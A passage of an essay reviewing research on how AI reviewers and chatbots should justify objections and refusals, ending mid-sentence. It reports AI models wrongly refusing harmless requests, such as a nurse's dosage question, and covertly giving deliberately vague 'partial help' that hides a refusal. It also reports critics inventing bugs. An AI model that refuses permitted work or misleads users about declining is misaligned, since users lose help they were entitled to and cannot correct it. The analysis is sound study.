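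An AI can choose, to some extent, which type of reason to give. Widyasari and colleagues asked ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, to rewrite human reviewers' comments with a particular type of explanation, and it produced the requested type in 88 of 90 cases. Those comments had already passed the filter for usefulness, but a model could presumably also find a reason that looks checkable for a mistaken objection. That would help the user only if the check exposed the mistake.

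### Which comments authors found useful

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird asked seven Microsoft developers to rate 145 review comments on their own code. The developers valued comments that identified functional defects or described situations where the code might fail. They saw no use in praise, false alarms or remarks about future work. They also saw no use in questions that reviewers asked only to understand the code, because the answers didn't improve it. They found a question somewhat useful if it made them think of another way to write the code.

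Bosu and colleagues then trained a program to recognize useful comments and ran it on about 1.5 million of them. When people reviewed a file for the first time, only 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, about half the rate for people who had reviewed the file before. The researchers suggest that first-time reviewers don't know the design, so they ask about it or report faults based on wrong assumptions. An AI that sees only the changed lines also knows little about the design and could make similar mistakes.

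In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu surveyed 160 open-source developers, who had a higher opinion of questions than the Microsoft developers did. Questions about the code ranked sixth among 15 types of comment, with an average rating of 3.99 out of 5. The methods may explain part of the difference, because the survey used clear examples the researchers had chosen, while the Microsoft developers rated a random selection of comments they had received. One respondent wanted reviewers to point to specific lines, documentation or earlier discussions where they could, or to provide examples.

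### AI critics

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries of stories and articles, hoping to help people judge AI output that they could not easily evaluate alone. One critique in their data was that a summary should have mentioned that the story takes place in a video game, which a reader can confirm because the story names Minecraft. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people with critiques were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw.

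But the models seemed to detect some flaws that they did not describe. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could judge whether an answer was flawed with how well they could describe a flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. An AI that objected only when it could point to something checkable might therefore leave out some sound objections. The models they tested are now very old, so the gap may have changed.

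*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) presented CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to review code. It quoted parts of the code and commented on each. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from the folder `/safedir`, so it checked whether a file's path started with that text. CriticGPT objected that users could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer could test this by requesting a file from a folder called `/safedir2`.

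To find out what CriticGPT missed, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

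CriticGPT also invented bugs. Its longer critiques covered more real problems but were more likely to include invented ones and trivial complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments, and the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own while catching a similar number of real ones. Fok and Weld's argument would predict this if the quoted code made false comments easy to spot, but McAleese and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of the quotations from the effect of having a second reviewer.

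Later researchers have trained critics without human raters. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when its feedback helped another model correct its code. On difficult problems, repeated rounds of criticism and revision as much as doubled the share of programs that passed their tests. But this training gives the critic no direct incentive to offer a reason that a person could check, since a suggestion without one would earn the same reward if the other model used it successfully.

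### Ranking the grounds

These findings suggest a ranking of the grounds an AI might give for an objection, from easiest to hardest to check. This ranking is an inference, because none of the experiments compared all five grounds.

| Ground | Example for the test-score function | What the programmer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Failing test | `average([])` stops with an error | Run it |
| Quoted line | Line 12 divides by `len(scores)` | Read the line and the code around it |
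| Cited rule | The project's guide requires functions to handle empty input | Find the rule and decide whether it applies |
| General principle | Code should not trust its callers | Decide whether the principle holds, and whether it matters here |
| Appeal to expertise | An experienced programmer would never write this | Find out how often the AI is right about such things |

When an AI objects that a program has a fault, a failing test is the easiest evidence for the programmer to check. She can see that the program stops without understanding the fault, which matters most when she knows less than the AI claims to. She should be able to run the test herself, because an AI's statement that a test failed is just another claim.

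A quoted line of code takes more knowledge to check, and it can mislead the programmer if the AI has left out the lines that matter. It is still better than a cited rule because the code is already in front of her. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source, so an AI that cites a rule should quote the relevant sentence along with the link. The programmer must then judge whether the rule covers her case, which she can often do from its wording.

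A general principle has no wording that the user can look up. She may agree that code shouldn't trust its callers and still think the precaution is pointless in a script she will run once. The AI can make such an objection easier to check by describing a caller that would cause trouble, which gives her a scenario to test.

When an AI appeals to its expertise, the programmer has only its record to go on. Deferring to that record can be reasonable, according to Fok and Weld, who criticize the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it is based on the outcome of each decision. They argue that someone who is right 60% of the time makes a sensible choice by following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. But a programmer who defers this way will never correct the AI, and few AI reviewers have a record that would justify deferring.

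The ranking measures how easily a user can test the reason for an objection, which has little to do with how serious the objection is. A flaw in the overall design of a program may matter more than a crash on an empty list, but the AI may be able to support that objection only with a principle. An objection can also be mistaken even when the reason for it checks out. For example, `average([])` will fail every time the programmer runs it, even if her program never passes the function an empty list.

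## The case for giving both sides or asking a question

A programmer who can't check an AI's objection, for example because it concerns a library she doesn't know, can only judge how convincing the reason sounds. Some researchers argue that one-sided reasons are risky for such users because they persuade whether or not they are right, as in Kim and colleagues' study. These researchers want the AI to also give the case against its own conclusion, or to ask a question that lets the user find the flaw herself.

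In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 people judged news headlines with an AI's help. When the AI mislabeled a headline, a deceptive explanation shifted people's beliefs more than the wrong label alone, and it could make them doubt true headlines. A mistaken objection might do the same to a user who was right, though nobody designed it to deceive.

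### Both sides of an exam answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates because they wanted participants who could follow an argument but mostly couldn't check its conclusion. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Four of the eight answers were right. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

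Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw R1's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or reasons why it might be correct followed by reasons why it might not. A different model wrote the explanations afterwards, with the same instructions for right and wrong answers.

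Palod and colleagues' main measure is how often people's trust was misplaced:

*False trust = wrong answers judged right ÷ all answers judged right*

Someone who accepted every answer would have a false trust of 50%, because half of the answers were wrong. The measure ignores correct answers that people reject, so a very suspicious person can score well by accepting only the one answer she is sure of. The table therefore combines false trust with the paper's other main results.

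| What people saw | Answers judged right | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (derived) | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Case for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Case for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
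| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |

Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of correct judgments is the average of the two columns before it. This means the share of wrong answers caught is twice the share of correct judgments, minus the share of right answers accepted. A direct count elsewhere in the paper differs from these figures by little more than a percentage point.

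People who saw only the case for an answer caught about 42% of wrong answers, compared with 47% for people who saw no explanation and 53% for people who saw both sides. Critics of one-sided reasons would expect this pattern, but each figure is based on only about 100 judgments. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between 42% and 53% runs from about −2 to 25 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

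Their abstract also claims too much. It calls the two-sided explanation the only one that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the full trace judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%). False trust was also lower with every kind of explanation than with none. The paper does report a higher F0.5 score for two-sided explanations (.606) than for traces (.589), but the .589 appears to be a mistake. F0.5 combines the share of accepted answers that were right (57.9% for traces) with the share of right answers that people accepted (76.0%), and gives more weight to the first. Those two figures produce a score of .608 for traces.

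The traces helped, but probably not because people understood them. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people tried to identify which steps in AI reasoning texts depended on which others. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Palod and colleagues' participants may instead have benefited from treating a confusing trace as a warning. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. They called the one-sided explanations helpful most often (83.0% of the time) but caught the fewest errors with them. A company that relied on user ratings might therefore choose the worst option for catching mistakes.

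The results also varied with what people knew. Among those who thought they might solve a problem given more time, 64.0% judged the answer correctly when shown both sides, compared with 47.4% when shown the answer alone. Those who said they couldn't solve it, whom this approach should help most, did slightly better with full traces than with both sides (58.9% against 56.7%). Those who said they already knew the answer did worst with both sides, with 61.5% judging correctly, compared with 80.0% when shown the answer alone. Their false trust was almost the same either way, so seeing the opposing case apparently led some of them to reject right answers. Few people were in this group, but users who know the answer are the best placed to correct an AI.

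### Matching the reasons to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) suggest giving each user only the side she is likely to neglect. Their experiments more closely resemble an AI raising an objection, because they measured what people did when the AI contradicted an answer they had already given.

Some participants were graduates answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. Each worked through 30 problems. They answered a problem, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final choice and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

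In some versions, the AI gave three or four sentences supporting its answer when the person's trust was below 5. In others, when trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong, while keeping its answer. Compared with no explanation, the supporting reasons reduced mistaken rejections at low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. The opposing reasons reduced mistaken acceptances at high trust by 10% to 23%.

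Giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. Always showing opposing reasons helped less than showing them occasionally, and when the AI was overconfident, trusting users did worse if they always saw opposing reasons than if they saw no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining opposing reasons closely if they always see them. The same might happen if an AI reviewer argued against itself in every comment.

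These experiments used a simulated AI, but the researchers repeated the science task with a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group.

| Outcome when the AI and the person disagreed | No explanation | Explanation chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct (trust low or high) | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| AI right but person rejected its answer (trust low) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
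| AI wrong but person accepted its answer (trust high) | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no extra text reduced overreliance among trusting users.

This method would be difficult to apply to ordinary objections. A chatbot doesn't normally ask users to rate their trust, and the best of the researchers' five ways of estimating it correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. The method also treats low trust as a bias to correct. A programmer may distrust an AI reviewer because it has just misread her code three times, and she would then get only the arguments in its favor. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that people could use such techniques to manipulate users, and suggest telling users when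 an AI is modeling their trust.

### Evidence about the user's own idea

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes that an AI stop arguing for its own answer. He imagines two friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always says which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you mention, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

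Miller thinks that most AI advice resembles Bluster's, and proposes evaluative AI, which is modeled on Prudence. The software first rules out unlikely options. The person then picks one of the rest to examine, sees the evidence for and against it, and either keeps it or moves on to another. In one example, a doctor suspects that a patient's skin lesion is a basal cell carcinoma. The software shows the doctor the evidence for this (the lesion's location on the back, its color, the scarring and the occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color), and the doctor makes the diagnosis.

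Part of Miller's case rests on a study of trainee anesthesiologists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about all the options did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A user who makes a claim or submits code has already reached a conclusion, so an AI could help her with the second step by supplying evidence against it.

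Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people, who had to decide whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI scored how far each feature of a house, such as its age, supported each price level:

*Weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature at this price level ÷ probability of the feature at the other levels)*

If old houses are twice as common among cheap houses as among the rest, a house's age gives the "low" option a weight of log 2. A negative weight counts against an option. The AI's predictions were wrong for half the houses.

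| What people saw | Followed a wrong prediction | Departed from a right prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all three price levels, with no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People in the last group followed far fewer wrong predictions than those who saw the prediction, but departed from somewhat more right ones. Both groups took about 18 minutes. The last group had little protection when the evidence itself was misleading. For one high-priced house, the evidence favored "medium" on every feature and counted strongly against "high", and everyone who saw it in a follow-up experiment chose "medium".

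For the test-score function, the AI would start from the programmer's belief that callers never pass an empty list. It might report that two callers reject empty files but it found no such check in a third, which runs every night. She could then look at the third caller, or explain that its input always comes from one of the other two. This works well for objections that depend on context, but less well when the AI knows she is wrong, because a balanced list of evidence can hide the disagreement, as many replies in the *Haystack* experiment did.

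Miller recommends the method only for important decisions that come up rarely and leave people time to explore. It probably takes more mental effort than following a recommendation, so a programmer with 40 review comments to get through before lunch may prefer Bluster's recommendations.

Miller also criticizes contrastive explanations, in which an AI says why it chose one answer over another, because they are meant only to persuade people that the AI is right. Such explanations may still be useful for teaching. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes an AI that contrasted its reasoning with the answer a person was likely to give. People who saw these explanations improved their own skills more than people who saw one-sided ones, with no loss of accuracy. An AI that objects doesn't have to guess what the user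 thinks, because they have already said it.

### Asking instead of telling

An AI can also phrase its objection as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. One statement, reproduced in Microsoft's design advice page *AI-framed questioning*, claimed that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity because a British equality bill from 2010 was repealed. The AI asked whether one bill's failure meant that other government actions would fail too. People who saw such questions were better at spotting flawed statements than people who saw the AI's explanations or had no help. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want to check other sources.

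The explanations in this comparison came from a system that was always right, so the result doesn't show what happens when an AI asks a question based on a mistake. The question about the bill is also leading. It may have worked because it contains a complete objection, including the faulty step and the reason it is faulty, so the reader only has to say no. Questions that reviewers ask only to understand the code, which the developers studied by Bosu and colleagues found useless, contain no such objection.

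Experts may have less patience for questions than the public. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) added questions to a tool for choosing back pain treatments and interviewed six spine specialists about it. One question was whether it mattered that the patient was 47. The specialists generally didn't find the questions very helpful, because they already considered some of the factors and thought others unimportant. They thought the questions might be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for novices who might otherwise follow the tool blindly. They wanted questions that fit the case, raised something outside their usual reasoning and had an answer they could act on. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write the questions instead, a few of its questions mentioned facts that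 weren't in the data, such as hemoglobin levels.

"Can `scores` be empty here, for example if nobody took the test?" passes these tests if the programmer hadn't thought of it, while "Have you considered edge cases?" fails most of them. The programmer probably knows whether `scores` can be empty and the AI doesn't, so her reply could settle the matter before the AI objects. A question makes less sense when the AI has the relevant fact. If a user writes that the peregrine falcon is on the US endangered list, asking "Are you sure about that?" only withholds the correction.

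### False balance, weak arguments and length

If an AI always argues against itself, it could create what journalists call false balance when it is plainly right, by giving a baseless view the same weight as a sound one. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 67.7% of right answers when they saw both sides, compared with 75.0% when they saw only the case in favor. They made up for this by catching more errors, but there were many to catch because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

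If the AI had been right 70% of the time, like Ana's reviewer, and people had reacted the same way, they would have judged about 63% of answers correctly with both sides and 65% with the one-sided explanation. The two methods would do equally well if the AI were right about 61% of the time. A similar calculation for Le and colleagues' experiment puts the break-even point at about 76%. If the AI were right more often than that, the extra good predictions people passed up would outnumber the bad ones they avoided. These thresholds are rough, and they apply only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but a hospital might accept several needless doubts to prevent one wrong diagnosis.

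Another difficulty is that a model can produce an opposing case even when it has no real objection. Palod and colleagues give an example in which R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly. When asked why the answer might be wrong, the second model listed possible mistakes, such as misusing a symmetry rule or forgetting to halve a result, but none that R1 had made. A reader who can't follow the mathematics may think the list gives real reason to doubt the answer. A weak opposing case could do more harm when the answer is wrong, because if the model misses the actual error, the reader may think the answer has been seriously tested.

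Two-sided text can also take longer to read. Palod and colleagues allowed the model 250 words for each side, so the explanation could be twice as long as the one-sided version. Le and colleagues found no difference in time, but their participants read charts instead of paragraphs.

The AI can reduce all of these problems by giving the opposing case only when it has a specific one, and by keeping it short. For example, with "This will crash on an empty list, unless the callers rule that out", the AI states the problem plainly and adds an exception that the programmer can check, all in one sentence. If the AI has already read every caller and found one that passes an empty list, it should leave out the exception and point to that caller.

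### What a test of objections would need

Apart from Srinivasan and Thomason's, most of these experiments asked people to judge an AI's conclusion without first committing to their own. Even in Srinivasan and Thomason's, the AI gave a different answer but didn't say what was wrong with the person's. This could matter a great deal for two-sided explanations, because when an AI objects to a user's work, the case against the objection supports what she already believes. She may use it to dismiss a sound objection, so a method that reduces overreliance on an AI's answers could lead users to rely too little on its objections.

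Researchers could test which kinds of objection help users correct an AI by asking programmers to write short functions and then showing them an AI reviewer's objections, some right and some wrong. The programmers would know things the reviewer didn't, such as which files the program accepts. They would need this knowledge to correct some of the wrong objections, but could correct others by rereading the code. One group would see only the objection, a second would also see the reason for it, and a third would see the reason and one possible fact that would undermine the objection. A fourth would see a full case for and against, and a fifth would see a question. Everyone would have to wait equally long before replying, so that differences in waiting time couldn't explain the results.

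The researchers could then use Schemmer and colleagues' two rates to measure how often programmers accepted sound objections and rejected mistaken ones. They should also record whether programmers who rejected a mistaken objection had identified the AI's actual mistake or acted on a hunch. They would need about 320 judgments of mistaken objections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 42% and 53%. If each programmer judged four mistaken objections, that would require at least 80 programmers per group, more than three times as many people as Palod and colleagues had.

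## How much of a reason a refusal should give

Suppose the nurse who asked about the lethal dose of a sedative looks after sedated patients and wants to know how much room for error the drug allows. The AI takes her question as a sign that someone may be in danger and declines to answer.

On one view, the AI should name its specific concern. If it tells the user that someone could use the figure for self-harm, she knows which misunderstanding to clear up. If it says only that it can't help, she has to guess whether it doesn't know the answer, avoids all medical questions, or suspects her of planning a murder, and each calls for a different reply.

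On the other view, the AI should refuse briefly and stop. A nurse with a routine question doesn't need a paragraph about the value of human life. The AI knows almost nothing about her, so the more it writes about her motives, the more likely it is to insult her. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Claude Sonnet 3.7's reply to a request for a detailed guide to paralyzing a person with a knife. The model refused, then urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. The paper argues that this kind of concern treats the request as a symptom, and a crime novelist who had sent the request might agree. A long reason may also be inaccurate, since something the AI doesn't mention may have caused the refusal. And a detailed reason can show a person with bad aims what to disguise in the next attempt.

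The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a reason can be both specific and short. "I won't give a lethal dose, because someone could use it to hurt themselves" is 14 words. The complaint about lectures applies mostly to anything the AI adds after that, which the nurse doesn't need either.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its published rules for its models, told models to be explicit when they could not fulfill an instruction, subject to rules about privileged information, and then to follow any remaining instructions. That instruction follows a sentence about tasks beyond a model's abilities, so it may not have been meant for refusals on safety grounds. OpenAI also promised ChatGPT users "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", but mainly through the Spec itself, so the nurse might have to look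 for the reason in a long public document.

The 2025 Spec also ranked its rules. Users and the companies that build products on OpenAI's models could not override the highest-ranked rules, which mostly forbade serious harm and lawbreaking. They could override many others, and context alone could override the lowest-ranked ones. For example, a user who asked for a realistic pirate had implicitly allowed swearing.

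The nurse would benefit from knowing whether the AI refused because of a fixed rule or a default. Nothing she says about herself will override a fixed rule, though she may be able to show that the AI misapplied it. If the AI was following a default, a sentence about her job might be enough to change its answer. But she may not be able to find the rule, because a company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model can add its own instructions, which users typically don't see and the Spec doesn't include.

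*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for publishing the rules. The company writes that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. It wants them to be able to tell a bug from a feature and to point to the text when a model surprises them. It also acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, which is how it misreads people like the nurse.

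The same post reprints an example about moralizing, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply provides the plan. If the model first asks the user to consider whether such a company is ethical, it breaks the Spec's rule about assuming best intentions. Because the model should fulfill this request, the example doesn't settle how much moral explanation belongs in a refusal.

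OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in the latest version, dated October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that deliberately gave the nurse a vague answer and let her think it was doing its best would seem to violate this. A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to judge what a user wants. This could prevent the refusal if the nurse has mentioned her ward before.

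The update to OpenAI's Model Spec may also give models more freedom in how they word a refusal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the update drops most of the rules about style. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

### The reasons models give

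To find out how models refuse, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3, Grok 4.20 and several older or smaller ones. The prompts covered 14 categories, from violent crime to specialized advice. In 77% of cases the model replied without doing what the prompt asked. Another model, GPT-5.5, then sorted these refusals by the reason they gave. In a test, its labels matched human ones for 72 of 77 refusals.

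| Reason given | Share of refusals | How it might sound to the nurse (invented) | What she could usefully reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." | "Why not?" |
| Capacity: the AI is unable to do it | 1% | "I don't have access to drug data." | "Here is the data sheet." |
| Policy: the AI's rules forbid it | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow me to give lethal doses." | "Which rule? I'm asking about a safety margin." |
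| Ethics: the request is harmful, illegal or improper | 70% | "Someone could use this to hurt themselves." | "Then tell me the maximum recommended dose and the first signs of an overdose." |

The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Two models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family also mostly refused without a reason. Li and colleagues note that these three were older than the others and often used a stock phrase. Newer models therefore seem to explain their refusals more often, but mostly in moral terms.

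The refusals also sound very sure. About 90% were explicit, and none of the models hedged. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 0% to 4%.

The nurse would not have learned from an apology why the AI refused, so leaving it out has little effect on whether she can correct the AI. The lack of hedges matters more. An AI reviewer can admit that it hasn't seen the code that calls a function, and an AI that declines a request could write "I don't know why you're asking." That is usually true, and it invites the user to explain. Most of Li and colleagues' prompts were plainly harmful, so firm refusals were appropriate, and the results don't show how models sound when they have misread a harmless question. If models are just as firm in those cases, the user gets no sign that her purpose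 was in doubt.

Some refusals were also judgmental where that could do harm. About 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide or self-harm described the request or the intent behind it as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. Someone in distress may be less willing to correct an AI that has just criticized them. Li and colleagues did not test this, because they studied only the models' replies and not how people reacted.

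### What a wrongly refused user can say back

When the AI gives no reason, the nurse can ask for one in another message. Or she can keep rewording the question until something works, without learning what the problem was. In about 2% of cases in the study, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could reply, so a user would have had no refusal to respond to.

If an AI truthfully tells a nurse that it lacks the information to answer her question about a drug, she can easily fix the problem by pasting in the drug's data sheet or switching to an AI with a search tool. But if the AI actually refused because her question contained the word "lethal", she will go to this trouble and get a second refusal.

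When the AI cites a policy, it doesn't accuse the user of anything. She can look up the rule, if the company has published it, and argue that it doesn't cover her question. She can also complain to the company, which, unlike her or the AI, can change the rule. OpenAI hopes that people will point to its published text, but if only 6% of refusals mention a rule, few users will know which text to look for.

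The user could answer only some of the 70% of refusals that are on ethical grounds. "Someone could use this to hurt themselves" describes a consequence, so she can explain why it is unlikely in her case. "It would be wrong to help with this" gives her only a moral judgment, and she may well agree that helping people to kill is wrong. Her objection is that she didn't ask for that. A refusal that names the possible harm is therefore easier for her to correct than one that condemns the request, even though Li and colleagues' method would put both in the same category.

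How much a user has to explain depends on what the AI got wrong. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks where to shoot a good photo. If an AI refuses because shooting people is dangerous, the user only has to point to the word "photo", and the AI can correct its mistake by rereading the request.

The nurse's position is harder because the AI can't confirm that she is a nurse. But if it tells her why it refused, she can ask instead for information that would be safe to give anyone, such as the maximum recommended dose and the signs of an overdose. If the AI reconsiders when the request changes, she gets most of what she needs without having to prove who she is. She could hardly have thought of this request if the AI had told her only that it couldn't help.

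An AI can go further and suggest the alternative itself. Models offered help with something else in 55% of refusals and provided some in 39%. The offer can also reveal the AI's mistake. If the nurse asks about a lethal dose and receives the number of a crisis line, she can tell that the AI thought she was at risk of suicide, even if it gives no other reason.

### Which refusals people like

Researchers have mostly studied refusals by asking people how much they like them. Wester and colleagues compared several styles of refusal in 2024, and Li and colleagues report that people often found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or pointed them elsewhere.

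Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, borrowed three of those styles and added two. They asked 480 people to rate a total of 3,840 replies to questions that could be innocent or not, depending on the asker's motive, and gave each person a motive to imagine. For a request for classic jokes, the motive might be compiling a lighthearted coffee table book or finding jokes to turn against a group of people. Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

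| Reply | Admits that it is refusing | Gives a reason | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Yes | No | Worst |
| Refusal with an explanation | Yes | Yes | Better than a flat refusal, especially for transparency |
| Refusal with a suggestion of something related | Yes | No | Better than a flat refusal, but slightly worse than an explanation |
| Partial help | No | No | Best of the four refusals |
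| Full answer | – | – | Best overall |

Zheng and colleagues found that partial help did less than half the damage of a flat refusal. They conclude it is the best way to refuse, and they criticize developers for neglecting it. The nine language models they tested seldom used it, and the models companies use to score replies during training often ranked it last.

For a user who wants to correct the AI, though, partial help may be the worst option. The researchers defined it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and doesn't say that the AI is refusing. The nurse might read that sedative doses depend on a patient's age and weight and that overdoses are dangerous. She would probably conclude that the AI didn't know the figure. She wouldn't think to explain herself, because she wouldn't realize the AI had objected. The students in *Pushback in a Haystack* who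 missed an indirect disagreement were in much the same position.

People even rated partial help as more transparent than a flat refusal, although the flat refusal told them honestly what the AI was doing. This suggests they were rating how forthcoming the reply seemed. They had no way to discover what the reply left out, and they couldn't ask, because the researchers had written the questions and generated the replies in advance.

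People's ratings also had little to do with whether the AI should have refused. People liked full answers best even when they were imagining a harmful purpose, so a model trained only to please users would rarely refuse.

Votes from real users show a similar pattern. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. Pasch trained a classifier to identify refusals on ethical grounds, refusals on technical grounds (such as having no access to current prices), and replies that raised a concern but still attempted the task.

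| Reply | Won the vote | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Ethical concern, but attempted the task | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

After adjusting for the models involved and the length of the replies, Pasch found that mentioning an ethical concern while still helping lowered a reply's chance of winning a vote by about 7 percentage points, and refusing on ethical grounds lowered it by about 37. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from not getting an answer rather than from reading about the AI's concern. Technical refusals lowered the chance by only about 21 points, which suggests that people also dislike the ethical reason itself when it keeps them from getting an answer. But ethical and technical refusals follow different requests, so the reason may not account for the whole gap.

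Some of those refusals were probably mistakes. A separate tool for detecting unsafe content had flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. The other 70% included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters preferred the refusal 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't, so they were only slightly more accepting of refusals when the request was dangerous.

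Pasch's results offer some support for giving specific reasons. Ethical refusals won more often when they were longer and when their wording was closer to the topic of the prompt. A one-standard-deviation increase in length raised the chance of winning by 9 percentage points, while the same increase in similarity raised it by 1.6 points. Length made no clear difference for technical refusals. A refusal can be long because it explains the concern, lectures the user or offers other help, and Pasch's measure doesn't separate these.

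These studies all measured whether people liked a refusal, and none measured whether a wrongly refused user could get it reversed. Zheng and colleagues showed each reply only once, and Pasch excluded conversations with more than one exchange, partly to avoid attempts to talk a model out of its refusal. The two outcomes could easily differ, just as the explanations people liked best in Palod and colleagues' experiment were not the ones that helped them most.

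An AI could give partial help and admit that it is partial. For the nurse, it might state the maximum recommended dose and the signs of an overdose, then add: "I've left out the lethal dose, because someone could use it to hurt themselves." She would know what was missing and why, and might no longer need it. Pasch's figures suggest that the AI would lose little goodwill by stating its concern, as long as it also helped. Researchers could test whether the added sentence helps by showing people the same partial answer with and without it, letting them reply, and counting how many with a legitimate purpose get what they need.

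### Training on reasons alone

Reasons may also affect how often a model refuses by mistake. Developers commonly teach models to refuse by training them on example refusals. These usually begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain why. Kim and Kim made several versions of 256 such examples, for instance by moving the stock phrase to the end or removing it. They trained four small models on these versions, mixed with 1,024 examples of ordinary requests.

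They then tested the models on two sets of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to blow up a balloon, and two sets of genuinely harmful requests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

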